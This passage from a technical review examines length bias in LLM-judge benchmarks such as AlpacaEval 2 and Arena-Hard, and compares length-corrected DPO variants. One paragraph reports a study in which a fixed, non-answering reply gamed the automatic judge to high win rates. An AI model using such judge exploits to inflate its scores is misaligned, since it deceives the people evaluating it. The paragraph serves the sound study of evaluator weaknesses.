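Hu and colleagues applied the method to Tülu 2, a family of open models released both with and without DPO. DPO made the answers 39 to 45% longer. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo in percent and gains in percentage points.

| Model size | SFT → DPO, original baseline | Gain | SFT → DPO, matched length | Gain |
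|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.60 → 8.33 | 4.73 | 5.84 → 9.04 | 3.20 |
| 13B | 4.35 → 10.82 | 6.47 | 8.07 → 13.17 | 5.10 |
| 70B | 7.34 → 15.67 | 8.33 | 10.94 → 17.90 | 6.96 |

Between 68 and 84% of DPO's gain remains at matched length, so most of it did not come from length. The share looks smaller when measured in odds, which are better suited to win rates this low. DPO multiplied the odds of winning by 2.3 to 2.7 against the original baseline and by 1.6 to 1.8 at matched length. These comparisons are indirect, because the judge never compared a DPO answer directly with an SFT answer, and the longer DPO answers were sometimes compared with a different reference.

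The same work includes a rare check of LC win rates against human votes on the same answers. Twenty-five technology professionals and researchers compared the answers three models gave when told to be concise, to be detailed, or to follow a "quality enhancement" prompt that asks for relevant, logical and thorough answers. All figures are win rates in percent.

| Model | Instruction | Raw (judge) | LC (judge) | Human votes, original baseline | Human votes, matched length |
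|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 10.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 61.6 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Quality | 70.2 | 49.4 | 66.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | Concise | 11.1 | 25.7 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | Detailed | 50.8 | 38.6 | 46.1 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | Quality | 56.5 | 42.6 | 53.5 | 51.6 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Concise | 13.2 | 31.0 | 9.2 | 8.6 |
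| Qwen1.5 72B | Detailed | 42.7 | 38.5 | 45.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Quality | 48.9 | 40.6 | 46.6 | 43.2 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the LC win rate is unreliable because it is far from the human votes against the original baseline, by 24 points for GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers. That comparison is unfair because those votes include the preference for length that the LC win rate is meant to remove. Human votes at matched length are a fairer comparison, and they show that the LC win rate is too favorable to the shorter style in all nine rows. It is 6 to 22 points higher than those votes for concise answers and 1 to 10 points lower for longer ones. If that pattern holds for models trained to be brief, the LC win rate will overstate how good their answers are.

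Part of the discrepancy may come from AdapAlpaca itself. Its shortest references average 146 words, so a very brief answer is still compared with a longer one. The two methods also adjust different answers. AdapAlpaca shortens the baseline's answer to bring it closer to the length of the tested model's, whereas the LC win rate is supposed to describe the tested model's answer at the baseline's usual length, about 364 words. Another 200 words would improve some concise answers a lot and others not at all.

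### Formatting and tone

The LC regression has no term for headings, bold type, lists or tone, so a model that makes its answers shorter but more heavily formatted can raise its LC score if the judge favors formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) addresses this problem for the human votes in Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS, a research group, ran at the time. Chatbot Arena already ranked models with a logistic regression that estimates each model's strength. LMSYS added terms for the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. It divided each difference by the sum of the two values, so a 20-token difference counts for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Unlike AlpacaEval 2, this regression estimates one length coefficient for all models together.

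Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the three formatting features. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. Formatting still changed the ranking. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th place to 14th after a correction for length alone and to 10th after a correction for length and formatting, while GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 8th and then to 11th. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe how the Arena team extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

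LMSYS cautions that all of this is observational. Working through a reasoning problem step by step makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, and a regression on votes cannot separate the two effects. Others object to treating style as a nuisance at all. A textbook chapter published by Manning argues that style is closely tied to the information, and that a model people enjoy more gives them something of value.

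Arena-Hard, another benchmark common in papers on preference training, had no length penalty in its first version. A judge compares a model's answers to 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena with those of an early GPT-4. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.5 with its ordinary answers and 53.5 when told to answer in more detail. After they added LMSYS's style control, the ordinary answers scored 41.7 and the detailed ones 39.8. However, the correction may go too far for formatting. Answers written with extra Markdown, the markup for headings and lists, dropped from 44.9 to 34.9, below the 39.9 of answers written without any. An Arena-Hard score without style control is similar to a raw win rate.

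### What the judge gets wrong

Adjusting for length cannot correct a verdict that was wrong for another reason. The documentation for Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval* warns that automatic judges may favor style over factual accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues submitted a single fixed reply that answered none of the questions. It reached a raw win rate of 76.9% and an LC win rate of 86.5%. The LC rate was higher because the reply was short. This result shows that a high LC score does not guarantee a useful answer, though nobody suspects the developers of length-corrected DPO of doing anything similar.

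Newer judges may be less biased by length. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026, on pairs of answers from the benchmark MT-Bench. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, although the study used only one set of judging instructions. Several judges still favored whichever answer appeared in a particular position. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested length bias more directly, using pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Three judges, Llama among them, clearly preferred the expanded answers, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude leaned toward the shorter ones. When the shorter answer was a truncated version of a complete one, every judge usually chose the complete answer. A low correlation across ordinary pairs therefore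 does not seem to rule out a preference for padding. AlpacaEval 2's published scores also still depend on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, and are not comparable with scores from a different judge.

By 2026 AlpacaEval 2 was out of date as a ranking of leading models. The official leaderboard was last updated in December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary page from the software vendor Klu. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare training methods. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes another DPO variant, reports both raw and LC win rates, and Ayyagari chose AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard because they remain common in such work.

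Small differences in win rate may not be meaningful. In Ayyagari's comparison of ten models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, four of the nine neighboring pairs in the AlpacaEval ranking, based on raw win rates, were statistically indistinguishable, as were six of nine on Arena-Hard. Repeating an identical comparison changed the verdict about 5% of the time, but most of the uncertainty came from the limited number of prompts, so a perfectly consistent judge would not remove it.

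## Do corrected models give better answers, and are the answers shorter?

In most published comparisons, models trained with a length correction score at least as well as models trained with plain DPO on the length-controlled (LC) win rate, but their answers aren't always shorter. R-DPO shortens answers and barely changes the judge's verdicts. SimPO often wins with longer answers. Most of these results date from 2024, cover models of 2.8 to 13 billion parameters, and come from the people who proposed the method. Other groups have since reproduced some of them and contradicted others.

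### Equal settings and equal length

Park and colleagues tested R-DPO at several penalty strengths on the same dialogues and summaries as plain DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare 256 answers from each model with the answers raters had chosen in the dataset.

At the same $\beta$, the penalty made answers much shorter. The win rate rose slightly on dialogue and fell slightly on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. With 256 comparisons, a 90% confidence interval extends about five points in each direction, so the test could have missed a modest gain or loss. Still, GPT-4 rated the much shorter answers about as highly, even though it tends to favor long ones.

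Park and colleagues emphasize gains they found by comparing models whose answers have the same average length. Plain DPO writes its shortest answers at $\beta = 0.5$, which keeps the model close to the reference. R-DPO models with a lower $\beta$ wrote answers of about that length, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Both differences were significant. However, these models differ in $\beta$ as well as in the penalty, and the R-DPO models had moved significantly further from the reference model. A developer who wants answers of a given length therefore does better with a low $\beta$ and a length penalty than with a high $\beta$ alone. It is unclear how much of the 20% the penalty would produce by itself, but the comparison at equal $\beta$ suggests that it is little.

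One training run offers stronger support. Over two passes through the dialogues at $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's win rate peaked early, while R-DPO's kept rising and ended higher, and R-DPO's answers were almost half as long. Park and colleagues think plain DPO first learns to write at length and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

### SimPO often wins with longer answers

Meng and colleagues ran a larger comparison with four starting models. For the two "Base" settings, they ran supervised fine-tuning on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with public chat data, then trained them on UltraFeedback. For the two "Instruct" settings, they used chat models that Mistral and Meta had already released. Each chat model generated five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model called PairRM picked the best and worst as the preference pair. They tuned each method separately and reported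 that method's best result.

Each cell below gives the LC win rate, the raw win rate (both in percent) and the average answer length in characters on AlpacaEval 2. The last row shows results from a later rerun with better labels.

| Setting | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 / 12.5 / 1,477 | 17.4 / 12.8 / 1,335 | 21.5 / 20.8 / 1,868 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 / 24.9 / 1,808 | 27.3 / 24.5 / 1,784 | 32.1 / 34.8 / 2,193 |
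| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 / 15.5 / 1,585 | 17.6 / 14.4 / 1,529 | 22.0 / 20.3 / 1,795 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 / 37.9 / 1,883 | 41.1 / 37.8 / 1,854 | 44.7 / 40.5 / 1,825 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, better labels | 48.2 / 47.5 / 2,000 | 48.0 / 45.8 / 1,933 | 53.7 / 47.5 / 1,777 |

In the four original settings, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on the LC win rate and by 2.6 to 9.9 points on the raw win rate. In three of them, its answers were 13 to 26% longer than DPO's, so its gains there can't come from shortening. The extra length probably explains some of the raw gain, which exceeded the LC gain in all three. But the LC lead of about four to six points, which is adjusted for length, suggests that the judge also rated the content higher.

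SimPO's answers were shorter in only one of the four settings, Llama-3-Instruct, by 3%. That was also the only setting where the LC gain was larger than the raw gain. The raw gain of 2.6 points is weak evidence, because each of the two raw win rates has a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

Meng and colleagues concede that SimPO's answers are often longer than DPO's, but argue that it exploits length very little because its LC win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate. This is a poor test, since an LC rate above the raw rate mostly means that a model's answers are shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, whatever their length relative to DPO's. SimPO's LC rate was also lower than its raw rate on Mistral-Instruct (32.1% against 34.8%), where it wrote its longest answers.

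### A tie on raw win rate

In the July 2024 rerun, the group replaced PairRM with ArmoRM, a stronger reward model. DPO and SimPO then tied at a raw win rate of 47.5%, but SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate (53.7% to 48.2%) and its answers were 11% shorter.

One interpretation is that SimPO's answers are better. The judge tends to favor longer answers, so SimPO's shorter ones must have better content to win as often as DPO's, and they would presumably win more often if they were as long. The other is that the two sets of answers are equally good and SimPO's are more concise. In that case, the 5.5-point lead is only the regression's estimate of how the judge would rate longer answers that SimPO did not write.

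Comparing the two models' answers at similar lengths could show which of these readings is right. The second requires fewer assumptions, because the tie and the difference in length are both direct measurements. On Arena-Hard, which had no length penalty at the time, SimPO scored 36.5% and DPO 35.2%, and SimPO's answers were 13% shorter. That also looks like roughly equal quality in fewer words, which is useful even if the content did not improve.

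Changing the labels helped more than changing the loss. With the new labels, DPO's LC win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, higher than SimPO's with the old labels. Meng and colleagues themselves observe that the methods differ less when the starting model and the data are strong.

### What length normalization contributes to SimPO

SimPO differs from DPO in more than its treatment of length, so Meng and colleagues also trained it without dividing by the number of tokens. On Mistral-Base, the LC win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% and the raw win rate from 20.8% to 13.2%, even though answers grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters. They found long, repetitive passages in these answers. The judge therefore penalized repetitive length even in the raw win rate.

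On Mistral-Instruct, the LC win rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1% and the raw win rate from 34.8% to 19.7%. The answers on AlpacaEval 2 became slightly shorter this time, at 2,067 characters instead of 2,193, so excess length can't have caused the loss. On Arena-Hard they became longer. Length normalization evidently does more for SimPO than keep its answers short.

The experiment is less informative about DPO, because DPO's reference model already offsets much of the effect of length. SimPO without normalization scored lower than plain DPO on both models, so much of the gain from normalization in SimPO makes up for what it loses by dropping the reference model. Adding the same normalization to DPO helped on Mistral-Base and hurt on Mistral-Instruct.

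SimPO's target margin also contributes to its results. Setting the margin to zero lowered the LC win rate to 16.8% on Mistral-Base and 30.9% on Mistral-Instruct.

### Evidence from human readers

In September 2024 Meng and colleagues submitted a SimPO-trained version of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it to Chatbot Arena. It ranked 25th in the human votes, up from 36th for the original model, and was the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The group had used only automatic measures during development, so the result is good evidence that the training as a whole produced answers that people preferred.

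The SimPO model's climb in the human ranking does not isolate the effect of the length correction. The climb is measured from the model before this training, so it also includes the effect of new preference pairs labeled by ArmoRM. Answers on AlpacaEval 2 also grew by 17%, from 1,571 to 1,833 characters. Plain DPO on the same data raised the length-controlled win rate from 51.1% to 67.8%, compared with 72.4% for SimPO, and the two scored almost the same on Arena-Hard (58.9% for DPO and 59.1% for SimPO). The DPO model might have climbed nearly as far in the human ranking, but the group submitted only its best model.

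Lu and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model on about 480,000 preference pairs, once with DPO and once with SamPO, a length-corrected form of DPO. Thirty people marked the models' answers as acceptable or incorrect, using 500 to 1,000 difficult test cases in each of three categories. The table gives the percentage of answers marked acceptable.

| Model | Reading comprehension | Logical reasoning | Role-play | Average |
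|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 81.3 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 70.0 |
| DPO | 85.3 | 73.3 | 57.4 | 72.0 |
| SamPO | 87.5 | 83.6 | 63.6 | 78.2 |

With this many cases, the two-point difference in reading comprehension could be chance, but the ten-point difference in logical reasoning is too large for that. This is better evidence of improved content than a judge model's win rate, because the annotators decided whether each answer was acceptable instead of choosing between a longer and a shorter one. However, the result comes from a single training run, and the method's developers evaluated it themselves, with only two possible ratings.

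### SamPO, LD-DPO and iterative training

The next table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for three other corrections, as their developers report them. Each arrow runs from the uncorrected method's result to the corrected method's. The tests used different judges and training data, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Correction | Starting model | LC win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average length |
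|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamPO | Tülu 2 13B | 15.0 → 17.6 | 10.7 → 11.8 | 372 → 339 tokens |
| SamPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.2 → 32.0 | 23.3 → 29.0 | 422 → 375 tokens |
| LD-DPO | Llama 2 13B, Base | 6.7 → 10.4 | not given | 266 → 208 tokens |
| LD-DPO | Llama 2 13B, Chat | 25.5 → 28.2 | not given | 487 → 449 tokens |
| LD-DPO | Llama 3 8B, Base | 12.6 → 16.8 | not given | 235 → 144 tokens |
| LD-DPO | Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 40.2 → 44.0 | not given | 393 → 308 tokens |
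| LD-DPO | Qwen2 7B, Base | 10.2 → 12.1 | not given | 204 → 155 tokens |
| LD-DPO | Qwen2 7B, Instruct | 35.6 → 40.9 | not given | 437 → 356 tokens |
| Iterative length-regularized DPO | OpenChat 3.5 7B | 45.5 → 50.5 | 57.6 → 50.3 | about 5,600 → 2,045 characters |

SamPO has the clearest result, because both win rates rose while answers became about 10% shorter. If the judge still favored longer answers, it must have rated the content as better. The gain over plain DPO on Llama-3-Instruct is large partly because plain DPO raised the raw win rate there by less than a point. Meng and colleagues' DPO model, trained on newly generated pairs, gained more than 12 points from the same starting model.

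Lu and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B on the two datasets that Park and colleagues had used. On dialogue, SamPO won 82.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, against 74.5% for DPO, and its answers averaged 113 tokens, compared with 250 for DPO. On summaries, SamPO won 65.7%, against 61.0% for DPO, but its answers were longer, at 70 tokens compared with 54. The gain on summaries may therefore be partly due to length.

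LD-DPO had a higher LC win rate than DPO in all six settings, and Liu and colleagues report that its answers were 7.8 to 37.9% shorter. They do not give raw win rates for AlpacaEval 2, so it is hard to tell whether the gains come from better content or from shorter answers. The Base models' LC win rates are also hard to interpret. After LD-DPO, answers from Llama 3 8B Base averaged 144 tokens, or roughly 110 words, while the baseline's averaged about 364 words. The model's LC win rate of 16.8% is therefore an estimate of how the judge would rate answers more than three times as long.

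Liu and colleagues tested their three chat models on Arena-Hard and found that LD-DPO's answers were 9 to 13% shorter than DPO's. LD-DPO's win rates were about the same as DPO's on Llama 2 (10.1% against 10.2%) and Llama 3 (28.0% against 27.6%), and clearly higher on Qwen2 (31.2% against 23.4%).

Liu and colleagues' experiments with the discount $\alpha$ on Llama-3-Instruct also suggest that their LC gains come from more than brevity. Lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.5 made answers much shorter and raised the LC win rate, but lowering it further shortened answers only slightly and reduced the win rate. Ignoring the end of every longer answer evidently removed something that had improved the judge's ratings.

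In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) applied a length penalty like R-DPO's to iterative DPO, where answers grow longer much faster. In iterative DPO, the model repeatedly writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and training continues on the resulting pairs. After three rounds without a penalty, answers averaged about 5,600 characters, almost three times the length of GPT-4 Turbo's. With a penalty from the second round on, they averaged 2,045 characters.

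The penalty lowered the raw win rate from 57.6% to 50.3%, so the judge preferred the long answers to the baseline's more often than it preferred the short ones. The claim that the short answers are better rests on the LC win rate, which is least reliable when the two sets of answers differ so much in length. Other evidence counts against the long answers. The group found meaningless repetition in them, and on Arena-Hard the unpenalized model scored 18.1%, compared with 20.7% for the penalized model and 22.1% for a model with only one round of DPO. The group's examples of excessive length include an answer about why the moon is visible by day, which lists six reasons and wrongly states that the moon is always in the daytime sky.

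The first and third rounds of penalized training give a cleaner comparison because their answers were almost the same length, averaging 2,058 and 2,045 characters. The raw win rate, as scored by the judge, rose from 30.5% to 50.3% between those rounds. Repeated training on new pairs produced that improvement, and the penalty kept the answers from growing longer as training continued.

### Results from other groups

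Lu and colleagues evaluated the Llama-3-Instruct model that Meng and colleagues released and obtained an LC win rate of 43.4% and a raw win rate of 39.7%, close to the published 44.7% and 40.5%. SimPO's advantage over DPO was harder to reproduce. When Lu and colleagues retrained both methods on UltraFeedback's original pairs, SimPO had the higher LC win rate on Llama-3-Instruct (31.3% against 23.2%) but the lower one on Tülu 2 (7.8% against 15.0%). In the six settings where Liu and colleagues tested LD-DPO, SimPO beat DPO on LC in three, by less than two points each time, and lost in the other three. SimPO's answers were shorter than DPO's in all eight of these comparisons, the reverse of what Meng and colleagues usually found. Both groups were promoting their own methods, so neither had much reason to make SimPO perform as well as it could.

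R-DPO was more consistent, producing shorter answers than DPO in all five of Meng and colleagues' comparisons and all six of Liu and colleagues'. Its LC win rate was within one point of DPO's in eight of the eleven. The raw win rates, which only Meng and colleagues report, differ by at most 1.7 points. These results are consistent with R-DPO giving equally good answers in fewer words, although in several cases its answers were only 1 to 4% shorter.

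When Liu and colleagues retrained SamPO, it also beat DPO on LC in all six settings, with slightly shorter answers. Its leads were only 0.6 to 2.1 points, compared with 2.6 and 8.8 in its developers' own tests.

A rerun supports SimPO's main result more firmly. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained DPO and SimPO in Meng and colleagues' two Base settings. SimPO again beat DPO on both measures, with longer answers. On Mistral-Base, SimPO scored 20.0% on LC and 18.0% raw, against DPO's 12.9% and 10.6%. On Llama-3-Base, it scored 28.0% and 25.3%, against 16.9% and 14.4%. On Arena-Hard, however, SimPO scored below DPO on Llama-3-Base, 13.5% to 18.6%, whereas Meng and colleagues had reported 23.4% for SimPO and 15.9% for DPO.

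Xiao and colleagues also propose POET, a correction that cuts both answers in a pair to the length of the shorter one before training. Applied to DPO, this is equivalent to LD-DPO with $\alpha = 0$ for both the trained and the reference model, so it is also a partial independent test of LD-DPO. Each cell in the middle columns gives the LC win rate, the raw win rate and the length in characters.

| Starting model | DPO | DPO on equal-length pairs | Arena-Hard win rate (%) |
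|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 12.9 / 10.6 / 1,569 | 24.7 / 17.7 / 1,401 | 11.2 → 14.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | 16.9 / 14.4 / 1,644 | 28.4 / 21.4 / 1,403 | 18.6 → 25.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 65.9 / 63.3 / 1,998 | 70.4 / 58.2 / 1,615 | 36.3 → 29.1 |
| Gemma-2-Instruct | 78.4 / 76.1 / 2,026 | 79.7 / 72.2 / 1,756 | 61.2 → 61.7 |

On the Base models, answers became 11 to 15% shorter and all three win rates rose. On the Instruct models, the LC win rate rose but the raw win rate fell by four to five points, and on Llama-3-Instruct the Arena-Hard score also fell. Judged by the LC win rate alone, the correction improved all four models. The raw scores suggest that, for models that already write well, some of the lost text had helped their answers win.

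Xiao and colleagues argue that the opening of an answer largely determines its quality, and that cutting the longer answer in a pair gives the opening more weight in training. They therefore do not attribute the gains mainly to length. In their tests with a reward model, the originally better answer still ranked higher after the cut in 91 to 98% of pairs. Adding the cut to SimPO on the Base models raised both win rates but made answers about 10% longer, so a length correction can apparently help for reasons other than brevity.

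SamPO shortened answers far more in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), a study of how to update a model's knowledge. On a reading-comprehension test, the answers shrank to two words, but the model's accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 54.6% for DPO at the end of training. Two words may be enough on a test that scores only whether the answer is correct. The study used the same learning rate for every method, which may not have suited SamPO.

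The choice of measure still affects the ranking. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026), which adds a penalty term to DPO, treats the length-controlled (LC) win rate as its main result because longer answers may account for part of its gain in raw win rate. In its tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, doubling the weight of the penalty raised the raw win rate from 44.8% to 47.1% but lowered the LC win rate from 45.1% to 44.5%, while answers grew from 1,999 to 2,121 characters.

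Some of the smaller leads may be due to chance in training. The standard deviations that Meng and colleagues report are about the size expected from using only 805 prompts, and they leave out differences between repeated training runs. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) measured such differences by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 DPO variants. Plain DPO's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across the five runs. If chat scores vary by a similar amount, an LC lead of one or two points from a single run is weak evidence that one loss is better than another.

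## How much depends on tuning, data and the starting model?

A length-corrected model can beat a DPO model for reasons unrelated to length. Its developers may have tuned it more carefully, or the training pairs or starting model may suit it better. The method may also differ from DPO in other ways, as SimPO does by dropping the reference model and adding a target margin. The cleanest test of the length correction is to add it to plain DPO and change nothing else.

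### Length normalization on its own

Meng and colleagues ran this test in July 2024, after other researchers asked whether SimPO's components would also help DPO. Each cell gives the length-controlled (LC) and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 / 12.5 | 26.8 / 24.9 |
| DPO with a target margin | 15.2 / 12.1 | 23.0 / 24.6 |
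| DPO with length normalization | 21.0 / 17.7 | 21.7 / 20.9 |
| SimPO without its margin | 16.8 / 14.3 | 30.9 / 34.2 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 20.8 | 32.1 / 34.8 |

On Mistral-Base, length normalization alone gave DPO nearly all of SimPO's advantage on the LC win rate, but on Mistral-Instruct it made DPO worse on both measures. Meng and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. The UltraFeedback pairs they used for Mistral-Base have a strong length bias, whereas the pairs Mistral-Instruct generated for its own training are about equal in length. This explanation is plausible, because length normalization can only help if there is a length bias to correct. However, the two settings also use different starting models. The group's published search ranges also omit length-normalized DPO, so a poorly chosen $\beta$ may account for part of the drop.

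The table also shows the effect of dropping the reference model, because that is the only difference between length-normalized DPO and SimPO without its margin. Dropping it lowered the LC win rate by 4.2 points on Mistral-Base and raised it by 9.2 points on Mistral-Instruct. If the group tuned both losses equally well, SimPO's lead on Mistral-Instruct comes mainly from dropping the reference model.

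### What happens when the tuning is poor

Few developers have the resources to search for each method's best settings. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore compared DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO across a wide range of settings, using about 86,000 GPU hours. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on a filtered part of SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, and tested it on prompts from Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues. The two datasets have similar aims but different origins, like training data and real users' requests. A reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers, which the group capped at 256 tokens.

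For DPO they tried five values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.5, and for LN-DPO six values between 1 and 3.5. For SimPO they combined four values of $\beta$ between 1 and 2.5 with six margins between 0.5 and 1.6. They repeated all of this with several learning rates and with one or three passes over the data. The best run of each method gave these results:

| | DPO | LN-DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
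| Average length (tokens) | 120 | 101 | 92 |
| Wins against the dataset's chosen answers (%) | 77.1 | 77.7 | 79.5 |
| Wins against the SFT model (%) | 60.7 | 62.0 | 63.7 |
| KL divergence from the SFT model | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |

The three average reward scores were within 0.05 of each other, with DPO's at 1.6. Direct comparisons were also almost even, with SimPO's best model winning 51.1% against DPO's best and losing 47.5%. By this reward model's scores, length normalization gave equally good answers in 16 to 23% fewer tokens. SimPO's small lead may partly reflect its larger search, which covered 24 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, compared with five values of $\beta$ for DPO.

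DPO fell behind with worse settings. When the group compared the model at the 75th percentile of each method's runs, DPO won only 44.3% of comparisons with SimPO. Many DPO runs never improved on the SFT model. However, the length-corrected methods' advantage in length shrank as the settings got worse. Across the best quarter of runs, LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO.

How robust a method looks depends on which settings the researchers include. DPO scored best at low values of $\beta$, so including 0.3 and 0.5 lowered its average, though its results also varied more between runs at the low values. Ahrabian and colleagues say they widened each range of settings until the results leveled off or became erratic, which is reasonable but still affects how the methods compare. They recommend starting with SimPO, and see a case for LN-DPO where drifting from the starting model could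 damage other abilities. Their evidence comes from one model, one pair of datasets and a fairly old reward model.

### Adding components one at a time

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, sorted the ideas behind more than ten DPO variants into seven components and tested them separately. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three passes over ArmoRM-labeled pairs, made the same way as those of Meng and colleagues. The table shows how many points each component added to the average of four AlpacaEval 2 scores, the LC and raw win rates from each of two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

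| Component | Added to DPO | Added to length-normalized DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +1.76 | – |
| Mixed reference model | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Scaling by the uncertainty of each pair | +0.16 | +0.35 |
| Rejection sampling of training answers | +0.09 | −0.93 |
| Target margin | −0.74 | −0.51 |
| Squared loss in place of the logistic one | −1.21 | – |
| Extra SFT loss on the chosen answer | – | −2.26 |

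Length normalization was the only component that clearly helped plain DPO. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3% and shortened answers by 10%, while the raw win rate stayed at about 42.3%. Again, the answers seem to have become shorter without changing in quality.

The mixed reference model combines LN-DPO and SimPO. Let $\Delta_\theta$ be the chosen answer's average log probability minus the rejected answer's under the trained model, and $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. The logit is then

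$$z = \beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \mu\,\Delta_{\text{ref}}) - (1-\mu)\,\gamma$$

where $\mu = 1$ gives LN-DPO, $\mu = 0$ gives SimPO, and a value in between worked best. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SimPO's margin is really a substitute for the reference model, which would explain why adding a margin to DPO did not help.

Their final method combines length normalization, the mixed reference model and uncertainty scaling with a change to the learning-rate schedule, and it reached an LC win rate of 51.7%. Removing length normalization lowered the LC win rate by 6.0 points and the raw win rate by 5.5 points. Adding it to plain DPO had produced much smaller gains, so the value of a length correction depends on the rest of the method.

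Better tuning gave plain DPO much of the same benefit as length normalization. Tuned DPO reached 43.7% on LC and 43.9% raw, compared with 44.3% and 42.4% for the length-normalized version, for which the group had tuned only $\beta$. The main remaining difference was length, at 2,284 characters for tuned DPO and 1,942 for the normalized version.

The number of passes over the data mattered too. After one pass, SimPO led DPO by 10.0 points on LC and 3.8 points on the raw win rate. After three passes and further tuning of both methods, those leads shrank to 4.8 and 0.6 points. Meng and colleagues had used a single pass for every method because that generally worked best in their preliminary tests.

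Plain DPO's results also vary between research groups. Three groups have used it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the model's own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, labeled by ArmoRM. Zhao and colleagues report LC win rates of 38.0% after one pass and 43.7% at their best settings, Meng and colleagues report 48.2%, and Xiao and colleagues report 65.9%. Their scores for the model before DPO differ much less, from 22.9% to 28.4%. A corrected model's lead over a baseline taken from another group's paper is therefore very weak evidence that the correction helped.

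### Early tokens as a rival explanation

Xiao and colleagues credit the gains from POET, which truncates both answers in a pair to the same length, mainly to the extra weight it gives to the opening of an answer. To test how much the opening matters, they cut the answers in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at different points, had a model complete each fragment several times and scored the results with ArmoRM. Even very short fragments of the chosen answers led to higher-scoring completions than fragments of the rejected ones. The gap grew with fragment length, but more and more slowly.

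Experiments on Mistral-Base suggest that making the two answers equal in length matters more than training on their openings. Cutting each answer to half its own length raised DPO's LC win rate from 12.9% to 17.2%. Cutting both answers to half the length of the shorter one raised it to 24.9%. Both procedures train only on openings, so the extra gain must come from making the lengths equal. SamPO, which draws equal numbers of tokens from anywhere in the two answers, reached 22.4%, not far below the 24.7% of standard POET. D²PO, which strongly favors the opening by reducing a token's weight by 2% with each position, reached only 15.1%.

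Other results support the early-token explanation. Cutting both answers to a quarter of the shorter one's length still gave 23.5%, so the opening evidently contains most of what DPO needs. Xiao and colleagues also trained models to prefer safe answers, a task in which the first few words often show whether the model will refuse. POET raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 45.2% to 82.1% on Mistral-Base and from 78.3% to 87.3% on Llama-3-Base.

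SimPO already divides by length, so equalizing the number of tokens should do little for it. SamPO's random sampling left SimPO's LC win rate almost unchanged, at 19.6% compared with 20.0%, but POET, which cuts both answers at the same point, raised it to 24.2%. The position of the tokens may explain the difference. Xiao and colleagues found that early tokens have much lower log probabilities than later ones, so a long answer can have a higher average because more of its tokens come late. SimPO has no reference model to offset that advantage. POET's cut removes it, while random sampling preserves it. If this explanation is right, length normalization leaves some of the length bias in place.

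POET's effect also depends on how much better the chosen answer is than the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues tested it with SimPO on three sets of pairs for Llama-3-8B. It raised the LC win rate by 2.0 and 2.9 points on the two sets in which the chosen answer was clearly better, but lowered it by 2.8 points on the set with the smallest difference in quality. Cutting the answers reversed the ranking in about 6% of the pairs in that set, compared with 1 to 2% in the other two.

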